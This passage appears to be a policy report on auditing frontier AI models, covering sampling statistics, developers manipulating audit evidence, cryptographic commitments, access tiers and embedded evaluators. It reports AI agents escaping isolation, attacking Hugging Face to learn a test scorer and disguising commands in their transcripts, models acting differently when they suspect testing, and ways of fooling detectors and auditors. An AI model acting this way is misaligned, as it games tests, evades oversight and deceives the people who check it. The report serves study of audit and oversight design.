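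More runs would not make the planted behaviours representative, because the researchers chose them. A random sample was not possible, since nobody has a list of the behaviours that real models acquire by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention that their models may be easier to audit because behaviours from a short fine-tuning run may be less widely spread through a model than those that arise during ordinary training. The 58% success rate therefore applies to these 14 behaviours and cannot be taken as the probability that an audit of a commercial model would find whatever is wrong with it.

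Most games also provide little evidence about false alarms. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. When researchers included clean models, the auditors did poorly on them. In the stroke study, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models. Across the whole study, 60% of the listed problems that could be checked failed the researchers' preset test, though many of those that failed were real but tiny irregularities.

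Suppose that 5% of models have a serious flaw, and that an auditor reports some problem in 96% of the flawed models and 88% of the clean ones. A report of a problem then raises the probability that a model is flawed from 5% to only about 5.5%. A regulator could learn more by testing only the first problem on the auditor's list with further queries. The first problem was the planted flaw in 68 of the 72 runs on altered models, while on unaltered models the first problem passed the researchers' check in 6 of 24 runs. At those rates, a first problem that passes the check would raise the probability from 5% to about 17%.

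## What developers choose to show, and how the choice biases audits

In a real audit, the developer usually decides what auditors can see, and it has a stake in the result, unlike the researchers who made that decision in these experiments. The developer can bias the audit by withholding parts of the model because of what they contain, withholding parts for unrelated reasons, supplying a different version of the model, or letting the auditor publish only some of the findings.

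### Which way each choice shifts the conclusion

If a developer withholds parts of a model because they look bad, the audit makes the model look better than it is. Something similar has happened with advertising data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which regulators and researchers can search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams than a random sample would have shown them, because the deleted advertisements were, in Rubin's terms, missing not at random.

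Developers also withhold parts for reasons unrelated to safety, and the direction of the bias is then usually unknown. Suppose a developer keeps 20 of a model's 80 layers secret because they use a new attention design. If its engineers have tested the new design less than the old one, the hidden layers may have more faults than the visible ones, which would make the audit too favourable. If they have tested it more, the audit may be too harsh. A motive unrelated to safety doesn't remove the bias, because Meng's identity holds whatever the reason for the selection.

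If the developer supplies a different version of the model from the public one, the direction of the bias depends on the version. A helpful-only variant complies with harmful requests more often than the public model, so it makes the public model look worse. A version tuned to behave well for the audit makes the public model look better. An early checkpoint could do either, since later training may remove faults or add them. The system can also change during a study. Godinot and colleagues mention research on political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

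Publishing only some of the findings favours the developer if the developer chooses which ones. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts. An audit of 300 random prompts then has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the developer commissions ten such audits and publishes only the best, it has a 40% chance of publishing a clean result. Readers who don't know about the other nine will take that result as much stronger evidence than it is. Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge, because the missing passage could be damaging, reassuring or irrelevant.

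### Research on manipulated evidence

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in audits of fairness, where they call it fairwashing. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that has to explain an unfair model's decisions. The company gives the auditor a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the original. A dishonest company can choose an imitation that looks fairer than the model it uses.

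They proved that even an honest imitation understates the original model's unfairness, except in trivial cases. Suppose the original approves one group 20 percentage points more often than another. In both groups, the imitation approves 90% of the people the original approves and 10% of those it rejects. Its gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × 20, or 16 points. An auditor therefore can't infer dishonesty just because the imitation looks fairer than the original.

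The detector compares the imitation's errors in the two groups. An honest imitation makes similar errors in both, while a manipulated one approves too many people in one group and too few in the other. In tests on three public datasets, the difference in errors between groups was often much larger for manipulated imitations. A company trying to evade the detector could not reduce the visible gap below 10 points. The method works because the people who complain bring the decisions they received, so the company doesn't control all the evidence.

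Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a company that answers the auditor's queries truthfully and then changes its model. The new model must give the same answers to those queries but can answer any others differently. They proved that if the company's type of model can produce any combination of answers, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling.

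Suppose a lender has 10,000 possible applicants, half from each of two groups. An auditor tests 500 from each group and finds no gap in approval rates. The lender can then change the model's answers for the other 9,000, which could create a gap of up to 90 percentage points, and repeating the audit's queries would not reveal the change. Choosing the queries more carefully doesn't help, because the model's answer for one applicant doesn't restrict its answers for the others. With a simpler type of model, each answer does limit the rest, so choosing them carefully can sometimes help. In experiments on common models for tabular data, the more flexible models were easier to manipulate. Language models are more flexible still, which is a good reason to record exactly which model the auditor tested.

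An auditor may also know some of the right answers in advance. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) have the auditor compare a platform's answers with a set of labelled cases. A platform that alters its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes on these cases, so too many mistakes suggest manipulation. The labelled cases have to be secret. The paper proves that the method fails if the platform knows what the auditor expects, because the platform can then find answers that look both fair and plausible.

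Secrecy was often not enough. In experiments with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, in most cases all of the model's unfairness. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then varied the number of cases the auditor had from 100 to 5,000. As the number grew, the amount a platform could hide fell to almost nothing in only one of the four set-ups, recognising whether a person is smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the model makes few mistakes and altered answers stand out. On harder tasks, altered answers are hard to tell apart from the model's ordinary mistakes.

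Comparing the company's answers with a second source can also help. In one test on income data, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports catching manipulation 80% of the time when the company altered answers at random, but 57% when it shifted the model's scores.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates how selection affects an audit even when the developer cooperates. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

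They reached fairly firm conclusions about what had happened. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent over 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

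OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A sample chosen this way will probably contain too much of the attack and too little of what led up to it. For the final visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the message board's name. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. For example, they had assumed "PHASEONE" meant a project stage, and learned only then that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

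The investigators checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. The check didn't cover messages that agents sent elsewhere, because the sample came only from the board. Any auditor with two independent records of the same events can do a similar check.

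The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, disguising one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. They had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run most or all of the remaining agents. Greenblatt says they can't rule out that it misled them.

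OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. The report states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This safeguard is useful because the investigators can judge the importance of passages that readers never see. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Any resulting bias probably favours OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell how large it is.

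The investigators worked from logs, including the agents' written reasoning, not from weights or activations. They could report the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not examine the model's internals for other reasons. They also could not run new experiments on the main model, which OpenAI said it had encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

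Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw. That is a fair criticism, though OpenAI provided more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including a search for the training runs that caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Findings that depended on deeper access

Recent examinations have reached different depths. The table lists four for which the kind of access behind the findings is clear.

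| Examination | Who carried it out | What the findings relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | Messages and transcripts, including written reasoning |
| Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 | Apollo Research with OpenAI | Editing the model's written reasoning |
| Sandbagging game | UK AI Security Institute and two partners | Activations and further training, on models prepared for the game |
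| Awareness of tests in Mythos Preview | Anthropic itself | Activations |

Apollo Research reports that in the tests of o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's speculation about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such speculation. Ordinary test results may therefore make the model look better behaved than it is in use. An auditor who can only read the model's reasoning can see this speculation but cannot measure how much it changes the model's behaviour.

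Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview suggest that reading the reasoning is not always enough. Its researchers used probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, and a tool that translates activations into words, to arrive at the 6.5% rate of unspoken awareness mentioned earlier. The rate of spoken awareness was 0.8%. If these rates are accurate and cover the same tests, someone reading only the text would notice about one case in nine. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

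Outsiders without access to the activations can't make or check this measurement. A check would be useful because the 6.5% depends heavily on how often the tools raise false alarms. If the tools caught every case in which the model had such awareness, but also flagged 5% of the cases in which it didn't, a true rate of 1.6% would produce the same figure. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but an error could make the figure too high or too low.

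### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding parts of their models. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access can help outsiders copy a model's abilities into a cheaper one, extract private training data or find ways around its safeguards. Access to internals adds to these risks, and each additional person with access increases the chance of a leak. OpenAI's decision to lock away the model behind the Hugging Face attack had an obvious safety benefit, although it prevented outside tests.

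METR depends on companies to share information voluntarily, which also creates a fairness problem, because a company that lets investigators in will probably get more criticism than one that refuses. If auditors treat every omission as evidence of guilt, developers will have less reason to cooperate. Evaluators embedded inside a company could see more without taking files away, but the company would still control much of their work. Cryptography offers a way to stop the developer from choosing the sample without making it reveal its secrets.

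### Committing to the model before the draw

The procedure starts with a commitment, a short string that fixes the model without revealing it. The developer runs each weight tensor, together with some random padding, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer then hashes the strings together in pairs, repeats this until only one is left, and publishes that final string.

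The auditor then selects tensors at random. For Llama 3 70B, this could be the stratified sample described earlier, which contains 56 of the 560 matrices. The developer hands over each selected matrix with its padding and about ten intermediate strings, which let the auditor recompute the published string. If the result matches, the matrix belongs to the committed model, and the developer cannot have altered it after learning which matrices were selected.

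If ten of a model's 80 layers are defective, a random sample of eight will miss all of them about a third of the time. A developer who could repeat the draw in private would need about three attempts to get a clean sample. The random numbers should therefore come from a source that neither side controls, and they should be generated only after the developer has published the commitment.

The auditor can also keep secret which cases it checks. In the paper that describes the Meta case, Godinot and colleagues propose that the developer label a large pool of cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through a cryptographic method that hides which answers it reads. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, evenly split between two groups, a developer can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If the 400 are drawn secretly from a pool of 2,000,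 the developer would have to change 220 answers to have a 95% chance of passing, according to their formula.

An auditor is more likely to catch a developer who makes more changes. Suppose the auditor knows the true answers to five of the cases, and the developer has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. The extra changes then raise the chance of detection from 2% to 37%. In calculations using three real datasets, secrecy often about doubled the chance of detection, although that chance remained very small where one group made up only 8% of the pool. These gains are probably overestimates, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and a developer might need fewer. The method is also fast, taking about 0.12 seconds to retrieve one item from a one-gibibyte database.

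### Tying the parts to the model in use

A developer could commit to one model and run another. It may also be unwilling to hand over even 56 matrices. Zero-knowledge proofs address both problems by letting a developer prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the data.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a complete system of this kind for small models:

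1. The developer commits to its training data, then uses public random numbers to set the order in which training will use them.
2. It trains the model and publishes proofs that each training step followed the rules.
3. It commits to the final weights.
4. The auditor names a calculation, such as a count of how often the model ranks a certain item low.
5. The developer runs the calculation on the committed data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof.

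Anyone can check such a proof in about ten milliseconds, but making one takes much longer. For an image classifier, proving a single training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. One audit estimated an item's rank from a random sample to check whether a film recommender was suppressing it. Estimating the rank to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and to within one point cost $10.59. A copyright audit of an image classifier cost $108, and an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The method keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture.

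Language models need much more computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model with an earlier system, zkLLM. The newer *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. It is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware, but it does not yet hide the weights. An auditor who wants proofs for a few hundred random replies could accept such delays, but a company serving millions of users could not prove every reply this way.

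Sampling can reduce the computation needed for the proof itself. Anchuri and colleagues have the developer commit to every activation from one run of the model. The auditor picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the neurons that feed into it. The auditor then picks one of those neurons at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this back to the input. Checking isolated neurons works less well. A substituted model's activations typically looked wrong only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

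This takes the developer milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. Several attempts to forge activations also failed, but there is no proof that a better forgery would fail. The method also shows the auditor some real weights and activations. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately, using hashes to confirm that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

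*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks to models in commercial use. The developer commits once to the weights, number formats and hidden instructions it has deployed. After each reply, the system proves a random sample of the steps that produced it. With the default settings, it makes 105 checks in each of three groups. If at least half of the work in a group is wrong, each check has at least an even chance of finding an error, so the chance that all 105 miss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A developer who tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a sample that missed every error would still have less than a one in a trillion chance of succeeding.

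The guarantee doesn't cover skipped work below the chosen threshold, so a company could skip almost half of the work in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 checks in total and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof with a smaller set of checks took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has not yet finished proving that this version, the fastest, reveals nothing about the model.

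Secure hardware avoids most of this computation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the audit code into a protected area of a chip. The chip runs the tests and signs the result, which goes into a public register. A prototype ran standard tests on Llama-3.1. However, the method works only on certain chips, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trust in hardware, and sampling for systems that handle many requests.

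### What remains unprotected

These methods all show that something is genuine, but a genuine model can still be dangerous. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, they will still pass every check that they are the right weights. A small random sample will also usually miss a single bad layer, however good the cryptography is. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their proofs don't protect against someone who tampers with the training data before the developer commits to it.

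The auditor also has to check the replies that real users receive. If the developer knows which prompts come from the audit, it can run the committed model for those and a different one for everyone else. The auditor should send prompts through ordinary customer accounts and demand proofs only afterwards, which requires the developer to keep enough records to prove any reply. Song lists several things the system does not cover, including small changes to the output, false information from outside tools, and a model that deliberately shortens its own reasoning.

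Records need a different kind of protection than weights do. A commitment to a log shows that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. In the Hugging Face case, the agents disguised some of their commands before the system recorded them. Even if OpenAI had committed to those transcripts within a second, they would still have contained the false entries.

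Cryptography cannot force a developer to publish a bad result, either. If developers had to enter each audit in a public register before it began, readers could see if, for example, nine of ten audits had no published result. The auditor and the developer would also need to agree beforehand on what happens if the developer refuses to open a part selected in the draw. The auditor could count every refused part as defective, as in Manski's worst-case bounds. A developer could still refuse in order to protect a real trade secret, but refusing would not improve its result.

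## Access tiers and the findings each can support

An auditor and a developer have to agree on what the auditor may ask for before they can agree on what happens when the developer refuses to open part of a model. Most proposals deal with the kind of access (outputs, activations or weights), and few deal with which layers or tensors the auditor sees.

### Queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model. A harmful reply came from the system itself, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect what the system does. Querying also lets the company keep its trade secrets, costs less than deeper inspection, and works the same way on models with different designs. The auditor still has to know which model answered.

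Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. Once a regulator has set the presumption and the acceptable error rates, how much access the audit needs beyond queries is a statistical question.

An audit's result can depend on what the law presumes about the model. Suppose an auditor draws eight of a model's 80 layers at random and finds all of them clean. If the law presumes that the model is sound, the developer passes, because the audit found no evidence against this. If the law presumes that at least 24 layers are defective, the eight clean layers are just enough to overturn the presumption, because a random sample of eight would be entirely clean less than 5% of the time if that many layers were defective. The same sample falls far short of overturning a presumption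 that one layer is defective, since it would usually miss a single defective layer.

Cen and Alur note that queries can't reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. In some cases, they would supplement queries with token probabilities or information from related open models. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training pipeline, because nobody can tailor audits to every detail of every system and still audit on a large scale.

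### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues consider queries insufficient for a rigorous audit. They point out that an auditor limited to queries has trouble finding rare failures and can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

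With full access, an auditor can use gradients to search for prompts that break the model's safeguards, study its internal mechanisms, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. AuditBench has since given it some support, because the best tools there needed no access to internals, though the white-box tools it tested were narrow. Casper and colleagues mainly address which techniques each level of access makes possible, and only experiments can show whether a particular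 technique finds more than asking the model good questions would.

Apollo Research, in its policy paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), asks developers to provide activations by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose or recognises tests. Since it also advises evaluators to assume that recent models always recognise tests, it is in effect asking for activations in every evaluation of a leading model.

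It argues that safety training may stop a model from stating a thought without removing the thought itself, so thoughts are harder to remove from the activations than from the text. It also cites Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. These translations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested.

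The best reply is that the 16%, like the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, could include many false alarms. Auditors have no set of cases in which a model is known to have recognised a test silently, so they can't measure how often the tools are wrong. Developers may also find it easier to remove telltale signals from activations than Apollo Research expects. Khilar defeated a weight-reading detector by training against its signal, and a developer could presumably do the same to a probe it knows about.

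Apollo Research also asks for steerable endpoints. If a developer can suppress a model's internal signals of test awareness, outside evaluators should be able to turn the suppression on and see whether the model behaves worse. They would not need access to the activations, so the developer would reveal little. But the developer chooses which signals to suppress, and an evaluator who sees no change in behaviour can't tell whether the model is well behaved or the suppression doesn't work.

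The third request is parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This avoids having to define the right level of access for every audit, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, a developer whose staff never look at activations would not have to give outsiders access to them, which could discourage companies from looking.

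### Charnock's access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
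| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, full access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

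They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think leading companies could offer AL2 now. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information about what companies provide, so some evaluators may have had more access than the levels suggest.

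They also warn that more of one resource can't always make up for less of another. An evaluator with all the training data but only query access would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, and an evaluator with deep access needs more time to use that access.

### Brundage's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models. The most useful part of the scheme is its list of what the auditor still has to take on trust at each level.

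| Level | Length | Access to models | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, including logits | $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
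| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployed systems | Several million dollars a year | That the hardware and cryptographic tools are sound |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They regard AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. They stress that their cost estimates are highly uncertain.

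They also give examples of what an auditor could conclude. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing through an interface, it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might say that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

Of the assumptions made at AAL-2, the easiest to replace with sampling theory is that the sampled areas are representative. An auditor who picks the areas at random doesn't need to assume this, and random selection requires far less than moving up to AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues propose random sampling of logs as a safeguard for the highest levels, but an auditor could use random sampling at any level.

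They also describe several ways in which a correct finding can mislead. One, which they call portfolio blindness, occurs when an auditor examines a well-controlled flagship product but misses a riskier model that the company uses internally. In sampling terms, the internal model had no chance of selection, however many layers of the flagship the auditor saw.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

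A May 2026 RUSI report, which Google supported, rates how much each type of access would help someone steal, manipulate or misuse a model. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and takes its three access levels from Charnock and colleagues. The table shows its ratings for three types of access and three of the security risks.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
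|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium |

RUSI concludes that no type of access is free of risk and that access that lets someone change a model's internals is the most dangerous. It rates the risk of theft as medium even for queries. RUSI describes its ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also cover only the risks of access, so a developer can't use them alone to decide whether an evaluation is worth the risk.

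### Where partial access fits

Of the three schemes, only RUSI's explicitly covers access to part of a model's internals. Its version of AL2 includes "partial access of selected activations" but doesn't specify how many activations or who selects them.

Charnock and colleagues classify neuron activations as grey-box access but don't list them under AL2, the grey-box level. An auditor with activations from three layers therefore has more than AL2 provides and much less than AL3. Brundage and colleagues mention logits but not activations at AAL-2, although they say elsewhere that higher assurance will probably require activations.

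RUSI's matrix puts selected activations and complete weights in the same row and rates that row high for theft risk, mainly because someone could copy the weights. A developer that offers activations from eight layers would therefore get the same rating as one that hands over the whole model. Separate ratings would give cautious developers a reason to offer partial access instead of none.

The labels also mean different things in the schemes. Charnock and colleagues include the model's written reasoning in AL1, while RUSI puts the raw version in AL2. RUSI's AL3 includes the weights, but Charnock and colleagues' list for AL3 doesn't mention them. An auditor who plans to compare weights, for instance to test whether one model derives from another, should ask for them explicitly.

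Labels would be more useful if they also stated how many parts the auditor saw and how those parts were chosen. For example, "AL2, with eight of 80 layers drawn by lottery" and "AL2, with eight of 80 layers chosen by the developer" describe the same amount of access, but only the lottery supports conclusions about the other 72 layers.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on access, but experts interpret them differently. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They conclude that AL1 is the minimum and that full access to activations goes beyond the current state of the art.

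Apollo Research cites Appendix 3.4 of the same Code, under which adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes written reasoning and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. RUSI reads the Code as also giving independent evaluators access to internal components where appropriate. A developer could therefore plausibly claim to comply while showing outsiders no activations. Apollo Research wants guidelines that define state-of-the-art access, which would close this gap. These readings leave open how many layers an evaluator should see and who should choose them.

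The rules in the United States are weaker. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to give anyone access to a model's internals. There is no equivalent federal law. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

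Some companies have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

### Security without hiding layers

Developers fear leaks, and these have happened. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Charnock and colleagues add that token probabilities alone can reveal design details such as the width of a model's layers, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another.

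Secure rooms protect against copying by having the auditor work on the developer's premises or on a monitored device, under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues compare them to the clean rooms used during mergers, where a few people examine confidential files without taking anything away. Secure rooms suit audits that need a person to explore, but they may let the developer watch the tests and prepare the model for later ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the developer from observing the tests.

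With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an auditor can remotely run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. According to their comparison, this allows every other technique that full access does.

Remote analysis also undermines the usual reason for showing an auditor only a few layers. If the auditor's program runs on the developer's servers, it can measure all 80 layers and return 80 numbers, from which nobody could rebuild the model. The developer would still want to check the results before releasing them, because an auditor with unlimited requests could extract the weights bit by bit. The auditor needs evidence that the program ran on the real weights, which cryptographic commitments and secure hardware can provide.

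The tools are not ready for the largest models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, OpenMined's PySyft, on Nvidia chips with protected areas, but only with small models not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues expect the tools to need more efficient computation before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, a developer can reasonably refuse to export 80 layers of weights, but has a weaker case for refusing to calculate a few statistics on each layer.

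Some precautions take little effort at any level of access. RUSI recommends login details that expire automatically, records of each session, access limited to what the evaluation requires, and a security check on the evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors can also work inside the company that develops the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement, announced on 18 September, that gives evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk to the people who make decisions about it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

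An embedded evaluator can notice a model or training run that nobody mentioned, which reduces the risk of portfolio blindness. However, an employee's access does not necessarily include every model's weights or activations. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic also pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues explain that payment is a problem even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings.

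In October, Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR. Accounts of what METR could publish seem to conflict. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

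METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

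METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These protections help readers see what kinds of evidence are missing, but readers still can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Embedded access therefore solves the problem of partial access only for the auditor.

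An evaluation's trustworthiness depends on more than access. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A second auditor can repeat a calculation on eight named layers but can't easily repeat a month of conversations in an office.

### Matching claims to access

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim, and a higher tier doesn't always help. The table lists the minimum access that can support each kind of claim, based on the theory and experiments described so far.

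| Claim | Least access | How to choose the parts | What the auditor must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate of some behaviour, such as refusals | Queries | Random prompts from a defined pool | The pool, the number of prompts, and how the auditor knows which model replied |
| An average over layers or matrices | Measurements from a sample of them | Lottery, preferably within bands of depth and types of matrix | Each part's chance of selection, any refusals, the margin of error |
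| The number of dimensions in one layer | Activations of some of its neurons | Random neurons and random prompts | The layer, both sample sizes, the correction used |
| How often a model tells a familiar kind of lie | Activations from one late layer, with labelled examples | Deliberate choice of layer, tested on a similar public model | The kinds of lie in the examples, the rates of misses and false alarms |
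| Whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test | A steerable endpoint, or the ability to edit written reasoning | Random prompts | Who designed the change, and its side effects |
| Descent from another model | A few thousand weights from each attention matrix | Random weights from every layer | The models compared, the rate of false matches |
| A backdoor exists | Queries, once someone knows the trigger | Any method, including a targeted search | The trigger and how often it works |
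| No layer has a certain visible fault | Nearly every layer | All layers, or a lottery that supports only an upper limit | How often the method misses a fault, and how many faulty layers the lottery could have missed |
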